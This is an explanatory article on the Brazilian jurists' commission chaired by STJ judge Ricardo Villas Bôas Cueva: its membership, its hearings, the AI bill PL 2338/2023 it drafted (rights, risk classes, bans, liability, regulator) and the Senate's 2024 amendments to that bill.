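# Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and the Jurists' Commission behind Brazil's AI Bill, PL 2338/2023

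## The commission: its task, its members and how it worked

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva is a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. In 2022 he chaired a commission of 18 jurists that drafted a law on artificial intelligence for the Brazilian Senate. In 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, filed a bill based on that draft, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei* means "bill"). The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024, and in October 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

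STJ judges have the title "minister", so Cueva appears in Senate transcripts as Ministro Cueva, though he holds no post in the government. He stayed on the court while he chaired the commission, and his staff there helped with the work. At the first meeting, he said he had thanked Pacheco in person when Congress promulgated Constitutional Amendment 115, which made personal data protection a fundamental right, and again when Pacheco announced the commission.

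A Brazilian bill starts in one house of Congress and goes to the other for review. If the reviewing house changes the text, the bill returns to the first house, which decides between the versions and sends the result to the president to sign or veto. A commission of jurists has no vote in this process. It submits a draft, which the senators may adopt, rewrite or set aside.

### Why the Senate wanted a new draft

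In early 2022, three AI bills were pending in the Senate. According to the news site RedeGN, they were PL 5.051/2019 by Senator Styvenson Valentim, PL 872/2021 by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo and PL 21/2020 by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck. Bismarck's bill was the furthest along, because the Chamber of Deputies had passed it in September 2021.

It was deliberately a short text of principles. Bismarck explained it at the commission's first meeting (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). He and his colleagues had not tried to foresee everything AI might involve, but wanted to set some parameters and leave room for Brazilian patents, university research and new wealth.

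The bluntest attack on the bill is IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post by a researcher at the institute, which studies the internet and society. He accused the Chamber of voting too hastily and argued that someone had deliberately weakened the text because fewer rules leave private investors freer, but he gave no evidence for that motive. The objections raised in the commission's own hearings are more useful because they are specific about what was missing. Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur (the member who drafts and presents the report), summed them up on 18 May 2022, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

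Experts criticised PL 21/2020 for making fault the main basis of liability, which generally leaves an injured person to show that someone acted wrongly. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, of Data Privacy Brasil, observed that none of the three bills had a procedure for assessing risk. The bills also lacked a mechanism for coordinating regulators, which the country would need if several agencies regulated AI. Mendes's more general complaint was that principles can guide a judge well enough but are not always as good at guiding a developer.

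Some members held this view before the commission heard any witnesses. At the first meeting, Clara Iglesias Keller warned against the bill's encouragement of self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake, and Filipe Medon warned against a law that merely repeated principles from international documents. The bill also had supporters. Fabrício da Mota Alves, another member, promised Bismarck that he would have support inside the commission. From industry, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers, argued in Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) that liability should depend on risk, and cited a European Parliament resolution that kept fault-based liability for low-risk systems. He pointed out that a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm poses a very different risk from one on a city street.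 Even he wanted more than PL 21/2020 contained, including a central body to set basic rules and coordinate the sectoral regulators.

### The eighteen members

At the closing session on 6 December 2022, Cueva read out the full membership, which is recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The table lists each member's post or field where the sessions make it clear, and otherwise the issue they raised at the first meeting.

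| Member | Post, field or chief concern |
|---|---|
| Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva | STJ judge; chair |
| Laura Schertel Mendes | Professor; rapporteur; constitutional rights and discrimination by automated systems |
| Ana Frazão | Professor; the trade-offs between aims that most members shared |
| Bruno Bioni | Regulatory models suited to the Global South |
| Danilo Doneda | Professor; data protection; worked on Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD |
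| Fabrício da Mota Alves | Congress's representative, with Doneda, on the national data protection council; enforcement |
| Miriam Wimmer | Civil servant at the ANPD, the data protection authority |
| Wederson Advincula Siqueira | Jurist; did not speak at the first meeting |
| Claudia Lima Marques | Professor; private law and consumer protection |
| Juliano Maranhão | Professor; was lecturing on AI in the 1990s; incentives for investment |
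| Thiago Sombra | Economic gains from AI; the biases of the drafters themselves |
| Georges Abboud | The capacity of the state and the courts to deal with new technology |
| Frederico Quadros D'Almeida | Legislative consultant to the Senate |
| Victor Marcel Pinheiro | Senate civil servant, lawyer and academic |
| Estela Aranha | Regulating uses and their social effects instead of the technology |
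| Clara Iglesias Keller | Professor; enforceable rights and ways to contest decisions |
| Mariana Giorgetti Valente | AI in the public sector, possible bans, copyright in data sets |
| Filipe Medon | Civil liability and full redress for victims |

Data protection came up repeatedly. Wimmer asked her colleagues at the start to preserve what the country had gained with the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. Several others took that law and the Marco Civil, the country's 2014 framework law for the internet, as models for legislating on technology. Doneda was more cautious about the comparison because, he said, the concepts were already settled when Congress wrote those two laws, while the concepts for AI were not.

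### From the first meeting to the vote

Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022 by an act of the Senate presidency. Its task was to help prepare a substitute text (*substitutivo*), one new draft to replace the three pending bills. The members held a preparatory meeting on 24 March and formally began work on 30 March, when they approved their rules and a work plan. They had 120 days to complete their task.

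The commission first held 12 hearing panels, on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, at which about 60 guests spoke for more than 20 hours in all. Cueva's written speech for the delivery of the report, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), lists the guests. They included representatives of Google, Meta, the banking federation Febraban, the national confederation of industry, digital rights groups and the consumer law institute Brasilcon, as well as professors from as far apart as Amazonas and Rio Grande do Sul.

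According to Mendes, the speakers agreed that Brazil should regulate AI, that the rules should differ by use and by risk, and that they should bind the state as well as companies. On the second day, the panellists on risk accepted that the law could ban uses such as machines that make life-or-death decisions and facial recognition for public security. The speakers agreed much less about liability and about whether one central agency or the existing sectoral ones should supervise.

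The commission also invited written submissions. It extended the deadline from 13 May to 10 June and received 102 submissions from companies, public bodies, academics, civil society groups and individuals. It published all of them in full. ITS Rio, an institute in Rio de Janeiro, later cited this as a precedent when it asked the Senate for openness in a consultation on the bill (*Requerimento de transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023*).

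After the review of the hearings on 18 May, the members split into five subgroups. These covered concepts and principles; rights and governance rules; risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of the risks a system poses to people's rights); measures to encourage innovation; and supervision. Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente coordinated the subgroups. An international seminar of seven panels followed on 9 and 10 June. Its speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two European Commission officials, a representative of the US Federal Trade Commission and the head of the Africa Digital Rights' Hub.

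The commission was due to finish on 12 August, but on 14 July it got another 120 days under Act no. 12 of the Senate president (cited in Senado Federal, *Pauta 11ª Reunião*, 2022). The official log lists only one formal meeting between the seminar and December, on 20 October (Senado Federal, 2022). The members debated in internal meetings, "intensely" as Cueva put it at the close, and said very little in public. The public record therefore covers what the commission heard but reveals little about how it made its choices. Cueva said the commission had justified all of them in its final report.

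The commission voted on its report on 1 December. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), shows Mendes presenting it by video from Germany over a poor connection. Cueva asked for comments, heard none, and invited those in favour to stay as they were. The session took 49 minutes. The commission did not release the text to the public until the formal delivery.

Mendes stressed afterwards that the approval was unanimous and that the members had hardly imagined they would manage it. Frazão had predicted in March that they would agree on aims and disagree on means, and Sombra said at the close that the members were very different people. Cueva described the result as perhaps an average of their opinions. The unanimity seems best read as a settlement that all 18 could accept, not as proof that they thought alike. They at least agreed voluntarily, since a simple majority would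 have been enough and any member could have had a disagreement entered in the minutes.

On 6 December the commission delivered its report to Pacheco. Doneda, who had missed the vote because he was ill, had died in the days between the vote and the delivery. The report fills pages 4 to 915 of a supplement to the Senate's gazette. The draft law, just over 40 articles, takes up only pages 15 to 58, according to *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* (2023), a note by the law firm Covington & Burling. Bioni called the rest a library on the subject. The Senate attached the report to the three pending bills.

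### Chair, rapporteur and coordinators

The Senado Federal's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas* divided the work between Cueva, as chair, and the rapporteur, so calling the result "Cueva's draft" is misleading. The chair ran the meetings, set the agenda, organised the hearings and made the final decision on whom to invite. He could also delegate tasks and decide tied votes. The rapporteur consolidated the contributions and presented the draft, and she could merge members' competing amendments to the same provision.

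In practice the rapporteur, Mendes, did more than this suggests. The rules made the chair responsible for the work plan, but Pinheiro credited it to Mendes, and Cueva said she had worked everyone's suggestions into its list of themes. She also wrote the summary of the hearings. Mendes said the coordinators had produced several chapters of the draft and D'Almeida had supplied many technical notes. She called the report a collective work rather than her own.

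Cueva delegated readily. Alves presided over the hearings of 29 April, and the agenda for 12 May listed Doneda and Maranhão as panel moderators (Senado Federal). Cueva's colleagues thanked him for getting them to agree. Mendes called his leadership very consensual and said he had helped a great deal in reaching unanimity; Marques called him both gentle and decisive. Praise at closing sessions is weak evidence of how much he did, but fairly good evidence of what kind of work he did. Nobody attributed any article to him in the sessions of 1 and 6 December.

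### Criticism of the membership

Objections began on 23 February 2022, six days after Pacheco created the commission. That day the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 civil society and academic organisations, published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The signatories welcomed the commission but objected that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and took no account of regional balance or of the people whom AI systems affect. They added that opacity, discrimination and degrees of risk go beyond law and data governance, and require the expertise of computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. They asked Pacheco to appoint more members, and asked the commission to hold broad hearings and set up thematic groups with outside specialists.

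According to IRIS, the Senate's internal rules allow only people with legal training on such a commission, which helps explain why all 18 members were jurists. The rules do not explain why none of them was Black. Silva and Silva (2024) point out in *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* that people of African descent are the largest part of Brazil's population.

Pacheco does not seem to have enlarged the commission, since the list attached to the rules in March has the same 18 names that Cueva read out in December. The rules did, however, require members proposing speakers for the hearings to observe racial and gender diversity and a spread of sectors. IRIS counted 25% Black speakers among the 60, which its researcher called low but a substantial advance. On the panel about bias, Tarcízio Silva, co-editor of the 2024 volume, asked for an explicit commitment against racism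 and for means of enforcing it. The coalition sent in a written contribution (Coalizão Direitos na Rede).

Two years later Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) repeated the complaint and judged the problem only partly solved. IRIS and Ação Educativa both signed the 2022 letter, and Silva and Silva cite it, so these criticisms are one lasting objection rather than several independent findings. The hearings could not remove its factual basis, because a speaker on 29 April had 15 minutes before the commission, while a member had eight months and a vote.

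## The commission's draft: rights, risk classes, duties and liability

When Mendes presented the draft on 1 December 2022, she described three pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, classification of those systems by risk, and governance duties for their suppliers and operators. Rules on liability, supervision and penalties support all three.

Article numbers in this section refer to PL 2338/2023, which follows the commission's draft closely. In *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) thanked the jurists for sharing "the final text, which I now present". The Senado Federal transcript records Mendes reading out definitions and principles that appear in the bill almost word for word, and her account of the bans, the high-risk list and liability also matches the bill. The bill keeps the order of the commission's planning outline, Senado Federal's *Estrutura base do Projeto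 de Lei*, except that the impact assessment has moved from the chapter on risk to the one on governance. The Senate committee that later revised the bill said only that it had used the draft "to a large extent", in a report published by the Senado Federal, so some clauses may differ.

Article 4 defines an AI system as a computer system, with varying degrees of autonomy, that infers how to reach given objectives and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. A *supplier* develops a system, or commissions one, to put it on the market or use it in its own service. An *operator* uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The draft calls suppliers and operators "AI agents", so the term refers to people and organisations, not software. Mendes explained that some foreign texts call the operator a "user", but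 Brazilians would take that word to mean the consumer.

### Rights against any system

Article 5 gives anyone affected by an AI system six rights: prior information, explanation, contestation, human participation in decisions, non-discrimination, and privacy and data protection. Mendes stressed that these rights do not depend on the system's risk class.

Under the commission's draft, a person must be able to learn, before signing a contract or using a system, that it is automated, what it does, who operates it, what part humans play and what categories of personal data it uses (Article 7). Anyone affected can ask for an explanation of a particular result, covering the system's logic, the data and their source, and how far the system contributed to the decision. The explanation must be free, understandable and provided within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases (Article 8).

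People can contest a result or request human review only if the result has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests (Articles 9 and 10). They can, for example, challenge an inference because the method behind it is statistically unreliable or because it ignores their individual characteristics. An operator can avoid human review only by proving that it is impossible, and must then find another effective way to re-examine the decision. If the result is hard to reverse or could endanger life or physical safety, a human must make the final decision (Article 11).

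The draft grades systems by their use and, separately, decisions by their consequences. A person may therefore be entitled to contest a decision even if the system that made it is not classed as high-risk.

Article 12 bans discrimination, including indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group. Operators may still treat people differently if they can show a reasonable and legitimate justification.

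### Sorting systems by risk

A supplier must assess an AI system's risk class, and keep a record of the assessment, before releasing the system or using it in a service (Article 13). Mendes called this simple, since the supplier only has to check the system against a list. Because suppliers assess their own systems, the authority can reclassify a system after giving notice, and can penalise a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment.

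Article 14 prohibits three uses of AI as excessive risk. The first is the use of subliminal techniques that lead people to act in ways that harm or endanger their health or safety. The second is exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as those linked to age or disability, to similar effect. Mendes thought this ban was no great innovation, because the consumer code already forbids several such practices. The third is social scoring by the state, which means using a universal score based on people's social behaviour or personality to decide their access to goods, services or public policies. This ban does not cover private companies, and it applies only if the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate".

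Under Article 15, the police may use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge has authorised it in connection with an individual criminal prosecution. Even then, they may use it only to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress.

The high-risk list in Article 17 has 14 entries, covering safety devices in critical infrastructure, education, hiring and managing workers, access to essential services, credit rating, emergency dispatch, the administration of justice, driverless vehicles that could injure people, health care, biometric identification, migration control and three kinds of criminal or administrative investigation. The entry on justice includes tools that help judges establish facts and apply the law, so it would cover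 such tools at Cueva's own court.

Mendes described the list as closed, for legal certainty, but the authority can add to it and to the list of prohibited uses. Each addition needs at least one of nine grounds, such as large-scale use, irreversible harm, effects on a vulnerable group or damage that a similar system has already caused. The authority must first consult the sector's regulator and the public, hold a hearing and analyse the regulatory impact (Article 18).

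Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, objected to listing systems that predict who will commit crimes as high-risk. They argued that this classification approves the systems' use, and they wanted the bill to ban them, along with emotion recognition, police face recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. Their complaint concerns the bans in Article 14, since deleting the high-risk entry without adding a ban would leave crime-prediction systems subject to fewer duties.

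### What suppliers and operators must do

Article 19 requires all AI agents, whatever the risk, to be open about their use of AI and how they govern it. They must also manage data to prevent discriminatory bias, comply with data protection law, separate training data from test data and keep the system secure.

Article 20 places further duties on suppliers and operators of high-risk systems. They must document design decisions, automatically log each system's operation, test its reliability and take technical steps to make its results explainable. They must also assemble an inclusive development team. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and overrule its output and to stop the system, and they must know about the tendency to trust machines too much.

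They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (Articles 22 to 26), which has four stages: preparation, risk identification, risk mitigation and monitoring. It covers benefits as well as foreseeable risks, the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people exposed, test results and any remaining risk. If the possible effects are hard to reverse, the assessors must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The assessors need functional independence but may work for the supplier, unless the authority requires external assessors. The agents send the assessment to the authority, update it throughout the system's life and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets.

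Thiago Sombra, a commission member, told a hearing recorded by the Senado Federal in October 2023 that self-assessment was the bill's main example of co-regulation, because each company judges its own product. The authority's power to demand an outside assessor is therefore important.

The members debated at length whether to give the state a separate chapter, and settled on one article of additional duties (Article 21). Public bodies must hold a consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system, record who uses it and why, and stop using it if they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks that the impact assessment found. They must also publish their preliminary assessments for systems in every risk class.

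### Liability

Any supplier or operator whose AI system causes damage must compensate for it in full, however autonomous the system is (Article 27). Liability is strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For other systems, the draft presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. The earlier bill, PL 21/2020, generally required the victim to prove fault.

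Defendants can avoid liability under Article 28 by proving either that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an external event beyond their control. The consumer code, with its strict and joint liability, continues to apply to consumer relations (Article 29).

Azevedo and colleagues noted that a European Parliament resolution of May 2022 had proposed a similar split, and doubted that it suited Brazil. They pointed out that the Civil Code already imposes strict liability on activities that are risky by nature, while the bill makes fault the general rule for AI. They also criticised a phrase in Article 27 that limits strict liability to each party's share in the damage. A victim can hardly know how a developer, a data supplier and an operator divided the work. The second criticism seems stronger,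 because the phrase could restore some of the protection that defendants lose under strict liability.

Liability is another reason to doubt that the commission was unanimous. Palhares and Villela (2023) reported in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* that members had not agreed on it, partly because other laws, such as the consumer code, already had liability rules.

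### The authority, fines and exceptions

The executive branch would designate a central authority to enforce the law and coordinate with the sectoral regulators (Articles 32 to 34). Mendes argued that someone had to receive the impact assessments and update the high-risk list. Azevedo and colleagues supported a central body but wanted the law to guarantee its independence, because it would supervise other parts of the government.

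Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the system (Article 36). A company can be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infraction. A group reaches that ceiling at R$2.5 billion in revenue. For a group with R$100 billion, the maximum fine is 0.05% of revenue, so suspending the system or barring the company from using certain databases may be the greater threat. For prohibited systems, the authority must impose at least a fine and, if the offender is a company or other legal entity, suspend its activities in whole or in part.

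The authority may also approve regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new systems (Articles 38 to 41). Applicants need a plan for winding down the project, and they remain liable for any harm to third parties.

Article 42 lets research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine copyrighted works for text and data. They may copy only what they need, must not aim simply to reproduce the work, and must not unjustifiably harm the owner's economic interests or compete with the work's normal exploitation. Others may mine works on the same terms if they have lawful access and do not communicate the works to the public. Whether a company could train a text generator under this exception would probably depend on whether the generator's output competes with the works.

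### Three cases

The draft classifies a bank's credit-scoring model as high-risk. Its ban on social scoring doesn't apply, because that ban covers only the state. A bank that builds its own model is both supplier and operator, so it must classify the model, assess its impact, and document, log and test it. A rejected applicant can ask which data counted against them, have mistakes corrected, contest the result and request human review. If the model gives a neighbourhood lower scores and this disadvantages a particular group, the bank needs a legitimate justification. An applicant who sues for harm must prove the damage and its link to the model, but not that the bank was careless. To avoid liability, the bank must prove one of the draft's defences. An applicant who is a consumer can also rely on the consumer code.

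**Street cameras with live face recognition.** The police may not run such cameras until Congress passes the specific law that Article 15 requires. They would then need a judge's authorisation and would have to meet the high-risk requirements, including an impact assessment and prior public consultation. They would also need a regulation protecting those affected, and an officer would have to check each match before acting on it. Anyone the system identified could demand an explanation and contest the match. Someone wrongly arrested would not have to prove fault, but they might well face the problem of dividing the blame between the police and the supplier, because they would have no consumer relation to invoke.

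The article is flawed because, as Azevedo and colleagues pointed out, police cannot obtain a judge's prior authorisation for a crime they catch in progress, and the Constitution requires no warrant for such an arrest. The article also suits searches for missing people poorly, as there may be no prosecution to attach them to. The coalition cites error and bias as its reasons for a ban. In one Welsh trial that Azevedo and colleagues cite, more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts were false. Mendes herself told the senators in 2023 about a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested through face recognition in Brazil were Black.

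A shop's **product recommender** is on neither list, provided it does not manipulate shoppers in the ways Article 14 prohibits. The supplier must record its preliminary assessment, and both supplier and shop must follow the general duties. Customers must be told that the recommendations are automated, and can ask for an explanation. They probably cannot demand human review of a recommendation, because it affects them so little. If the recommender causes damage, the presumption of fault would apply, but shoppers, as consumers, can rely on the stricter consumer code. The presumption matters more to someone the code does not protect, perhaps a merchant whose goods the system wrongly hides. The merchant would have to prove the loss and its cause, and the operator would have to prove that it took proper care. Fault-based liability would therefore apply less generally in practice than Azevedo and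 colleagues feared.

### Did the commission copy the EU?

Pedro Ramos, a lawyer whose clients included technology companies, argued in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023) that the bill was extremely similar to the EU's AI Act and took little account of how such a model would work in Brazil. The commission's point of comparison was the European Commission's 2021 proposal, since the EU did not adopt the final Act until 2024.

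| | Commission's draft, 2022 | EU proposal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Harmful subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by the state | The same three |
| Live biometric identification by police | Only with a specific law and a judge's authorisation, for listed purposes | Prohibited, with exceptions for listed purposes |
| High-risk uses | 14 entries, including health care and driverless vehicles | Eight areas, plus safety parts of regulated products |
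| Other systems | General duties and rights | Transparency duties for some, voluntary codes for the rest |
| Rights of affected people | A chapter, covering all systems | No such chapter |
| Civil liability | Strict, or presumed fault | Not covered |
| Maximum fine | 2% of revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million | 6% of worldwide revenue or €30 million, whichever is higher |

Ramos is right about the risk classes. Even the vocabulary shows the borrowing from EU law. Several clauses on policing and biometrics use *pessoas singulares* for individuals, the term in the Portuguese versions of EU laws, while the rest of the bill uses the Brazilian *pessoa natural*. The entry on analysing crime data is close to a translation of the EU's.

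The commission adopted the EU's method of sorting systems by risk and added rights and liability rules that the EU proposal lacked. The final EU Act did add a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Mendes described the Brazilian bill as a combination of two models, one based on risk and one on rights. Pacheco traced the draft's definitions of discrimination to the Inter-American Convention against Racism, and Mendes linked its attention to bias to structural racism in Brazil. The commission had also asked the Senate's consultants to study regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

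### General-purpose models

Ramos also warned that a list of high-risk uses would quickly go out of date. Article 18 is a reasonable answer for new uses of AI, but a slow one because it requires consultations. General-purpose models are harder to fit into such a list. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the commission voted, and the draft has just one clause on general-purpose systems, which requires their suppliers to include the intended purposes or applications in the preliminary assessment (Article 13).

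Bruno Bioni defended classification by use at the 2023 hearing. He said the same technology, sometimes trained on the same technical parameters, may filter job applications or merely run a website's chatbot, and only the first use calls for special care. That is a good reason not to class every language model as high-risk, but it leaves open who has to notice when a model's use changes. If an employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, which its supplier never intended, the employer has an operator's high-risk duties and strict liability because hiring is on the high-risk list. But Article 13 assigns the preliminary assessment to the supplier, and under Article 22 that assessment triggers the impact assessment. Unless the authority steps in, the employer could argue that nobody was required to do an impact assessment.

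Juliano Maranhão told the same hearing that foundation models, the large models on which others build, had turned the market into a chain of infrastructure providers, model developers and firms that apply the models. He was more concerned about investment than about the definitions of supplier and operator. Sombra suggested labels and watermarks to show where one developer's role ended and the next one's began. Azevedo and colleagues wanted regulators and researchers to have access to training data. These proposals address harms that a list of uses can easily miss, such as disinformation from a general-purpose model.

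### What the commission left out

Just after the vote, Maranhão explained that the commission had deliberately confined itself to relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected. It left investment, public-private partnerships, and AI's effects on the environment and employment to later debate and possibly later laws. The draft lists environmental protection and labour rights among its foundations (Article 2) and regulates systems used to hire or manage workers. But it has no measures for people whose jobs disappear and no duty to report energy use.

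Azevedo and colleagues wanted such a duty for both water and energy. They cited a planned Google data centre in Uruguay that could use up to 7.6 million litres a day in summer, equal to the daily drinking-water consumption of 55,000 people. In 2023 Maranhão told the senators that the commission had considered rules to encourage investment but had not included them. He asked the senators to revisit the subject and provide for more flexible public procurement, public funds for computing capacity and closer cooperation between universities and industry.

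## What the Senate changed, and the bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Pacheco filed the bill in May 2023. On 15 August the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine the jurists' report and the pending bills. Carlos Viana chaired it, and the rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, a senator from former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL). Gomes noted in his report that Pacheco had asked for the committee. The committee had 120 days to finish its work but took almost sixteen months.

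On 24 April 2024 Gomes presented a preliminary substitute text and invited comments until 8 May. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), shows him thanking Mendes and Bioni, so at least some of the jurists were still in touch with the work. Gomes wanted a "living law" that could keep up with the technology. Orlando Silva, one of three deputies who attended, hoped the two houses would agree on a common text while the bill was still in the Senate.

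Gomes presented full reports in June and a revised one on 4 July, after three more hearings. The committee was due to vote on 9 July but postponed the vote at the request of Marcos Rogério, a senator from Gomes's party. The news site Brasil de Fato blamed the delay on lobbying by technology companies and the national confederation of industry (CNI), and on resistance from the right. The committee held one more hearing, on self-regulation, in September.

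Gomes presented a new version on 28 November, and senators filed 49 more amendments in under a week. On 5 December the committee approved his text in a 78-minute meeting. The plenary approved it on 10 December, after an agreement between the parties, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Both votes were symbolic, so there is no count. According to the Senate's official record, four senators opposed Pacheco's bill: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The plenary changed only some wording in Article 44. It also archived seven other bills, including PL 21/2020.

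### The two texts compared

The table sets Pacheco's bill as filed beside the Senate text.

| Matter | Bill as filed, 2023 | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions from scope | No list, but personal, non-professional users are not "operators" (Art. 4) | Personal non-economic use, national defence, and development and testing before release, except tests in real conditions (Art. 1) |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory before release (Art. 13) | Good practice (Art. 12) |
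| Explanation, contestation and human review | Explanation for any system; contestation and review for decisions with significant effects (Arts. 8–10) | High-risk systems only (Art. 6) |
| Prohibited uses | Three, plus limits on live biometric identification by police (Arts. 14–15) | Also autonomous weapons, predicting who will offend, and child sexual abuse material; live biometric identification, with exceptions (Art. 13) |
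| High-risk list | 14 entries, which the authority can extend (Arts. 17–18) | Narrower entries, which regulators can extend (Arts. 14–16) |
| General-purpose and generative models | One clause (Art. 13) | Specific duties, some only for models with systemic risk (Art. 30) |
| Liability | Strict for high and excessive risk, presumed fault for the rest (Arts. 27–29) | Consumer code and Civil Code, with rules on shifting the burden of proof (Arts. 35–37) |
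| Regulator | A central authority that the executive designates (Art. 32) | A network of regulators under the data protection authority, the ANPD; sector agencies come first (Art. 47) |
| Copyright | Exception for text and data mining (Art. 42) | Disclosure, the owner's right to refuse, and payment, with an exception for research (Arts. 62–66) |
| Workers | Hiring and management systems are high-risk (Art. 17) | The same (Art. 14), plus guidelines for public policy |

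The most fundamental change was to the preliminary assessment, on which the commission had built its risk classes. In *Complementação de Voto*, the statement that accompanied his November version, Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the assessment, saying it was important for sorting systems by risk. He also partly accepted an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli and made the assessment optional. These two decisions are hard to reconcile. A company whose system is on the high-risk list still has all the resulting duties, but a company that thinks its system is not on the list no longer has to document why. Gomes called the new approach more "ex-post" and much less "ex-ante". He wanted to move away from the EU's precautionary model and cited Mario Draghi's 2024 criticism of it.

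The Senate also weakened the rights of people affected by AI, which the commission had granted regardless of a system's risk class. The Senate text keeps prior information, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone, but people can demand an explanation, contest a result or ask for human review only if the system is high-risk. Gomes deleted the commission's separate test of "relevant legal effects", arguing that duties should depend on risk and that companies needed legal certainty. People seriously affected by a decision from a system not listed as high-risk therefore lose those three rights. Even for high-risk systems, the rights now depend on what is technically feasible.

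The Senate expanded the list of **prohibited uses**. It added the bans on crime prediction and autonomous weapons that Azevedo and colleagues had wanted, although an exemption for national defence may leave the weapons ban with little to cover. It also moved live biometric identification from a separate article into the list, but with wider exceptions, which include catching fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants. Because the bill itself contains these exceptions, the police would apparently no longer have to wait for Congress to pass another law. For a crime in progress, they would notify a judge immediately afterwards instead of seeking prior authorisation, an impractical requirement in the commission's text.

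The Senate shortened the list of high-risk systems. The entry on education now covers only systems that help determine admission, assess academic progress or monitor students. The separate entry on credit rating is gone, though a bank's model might still count as controlling access to an essential private service. The entry on the courts remains, without the exemption Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed for systems under human supervision. Gomes answered that supervision does not necessarily lower the risk, because people may trust a machine's results too much to question them. Tools that only support a court's administrative work are exempt.

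Regulators can still add to the list. In the committee's last meeting, Gomes argued that a closed list would become outdated and would unfairly favour companies with risky but unlisted products, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). However, he removed large-scale deployment from the grounds for adding a use, because most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data. That is a poor reason, since the ground concerned how widely a system is used, which has little to do with how much data it was trained on.

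**General-purpose models** have their own rules in the Senate text. Developers of models with systemic risk must provide technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies further down the chain. The text divides that chain into developers, distributors and deployers, in place of the commission's suppliers and operators. Some senators wanted a company's role to change only if it substantially altered the system, not if it merely used the system for a new purpose. Gomes refused because a new purpose can itself change the risk. As a result, an employer who uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can no longer assume that the duties stay with the original developer, which partly closes the gap in the commission's draft.

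On **liability**, the Senate dropped the commission's two-tier rule. The consumer code governs consumer cases and the Civil Code governs most others. A judge takes account of the system's autonomy and risk, and must shift the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the system's workings make proof excessively difficult. For risky activities, the Senate text relies on the Civil Code's rule of strict liability. Someone harmed by a high-risk system therefore has to persuade a judge that this rule applies, whereas the commission's draft made strict liability automatic for such systems.

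The Senate replaced **the regulator** with a network of public bodies, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The ANPD coordinates it and directly regulates only the parts of the economy that have no agency of their own. Gomes refused to give business confederations seats because the system coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors.

### The case of recommendation systems

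The bill as filed did not list the systems that choose what people see on social media. Gomes's substitute added them, and they were still listed on 28 November 2024. The news outlet Nucleo said the entry covered the curation, recommendation and automated distribution of content, in effect the algorithms of YouTube, X, TikTok and Meta. The platforms would have had to test and document these systems and assess their impact, as an employer would for a hiring tool.

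On 2 December Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas each proposed deleting the entry. Gomes had deleted it by the next day. He told the committee that it was too generic and that its imprecision could harm freedom of expression. He also deleted Article 31, which linked generative AI to the integrity of information, and a clause in Article 15. That clause let regulators treat risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism as grounds for adding a high-risk use. Gomes had added freedom of expression to the clause a week earlier to give the right more prominence.

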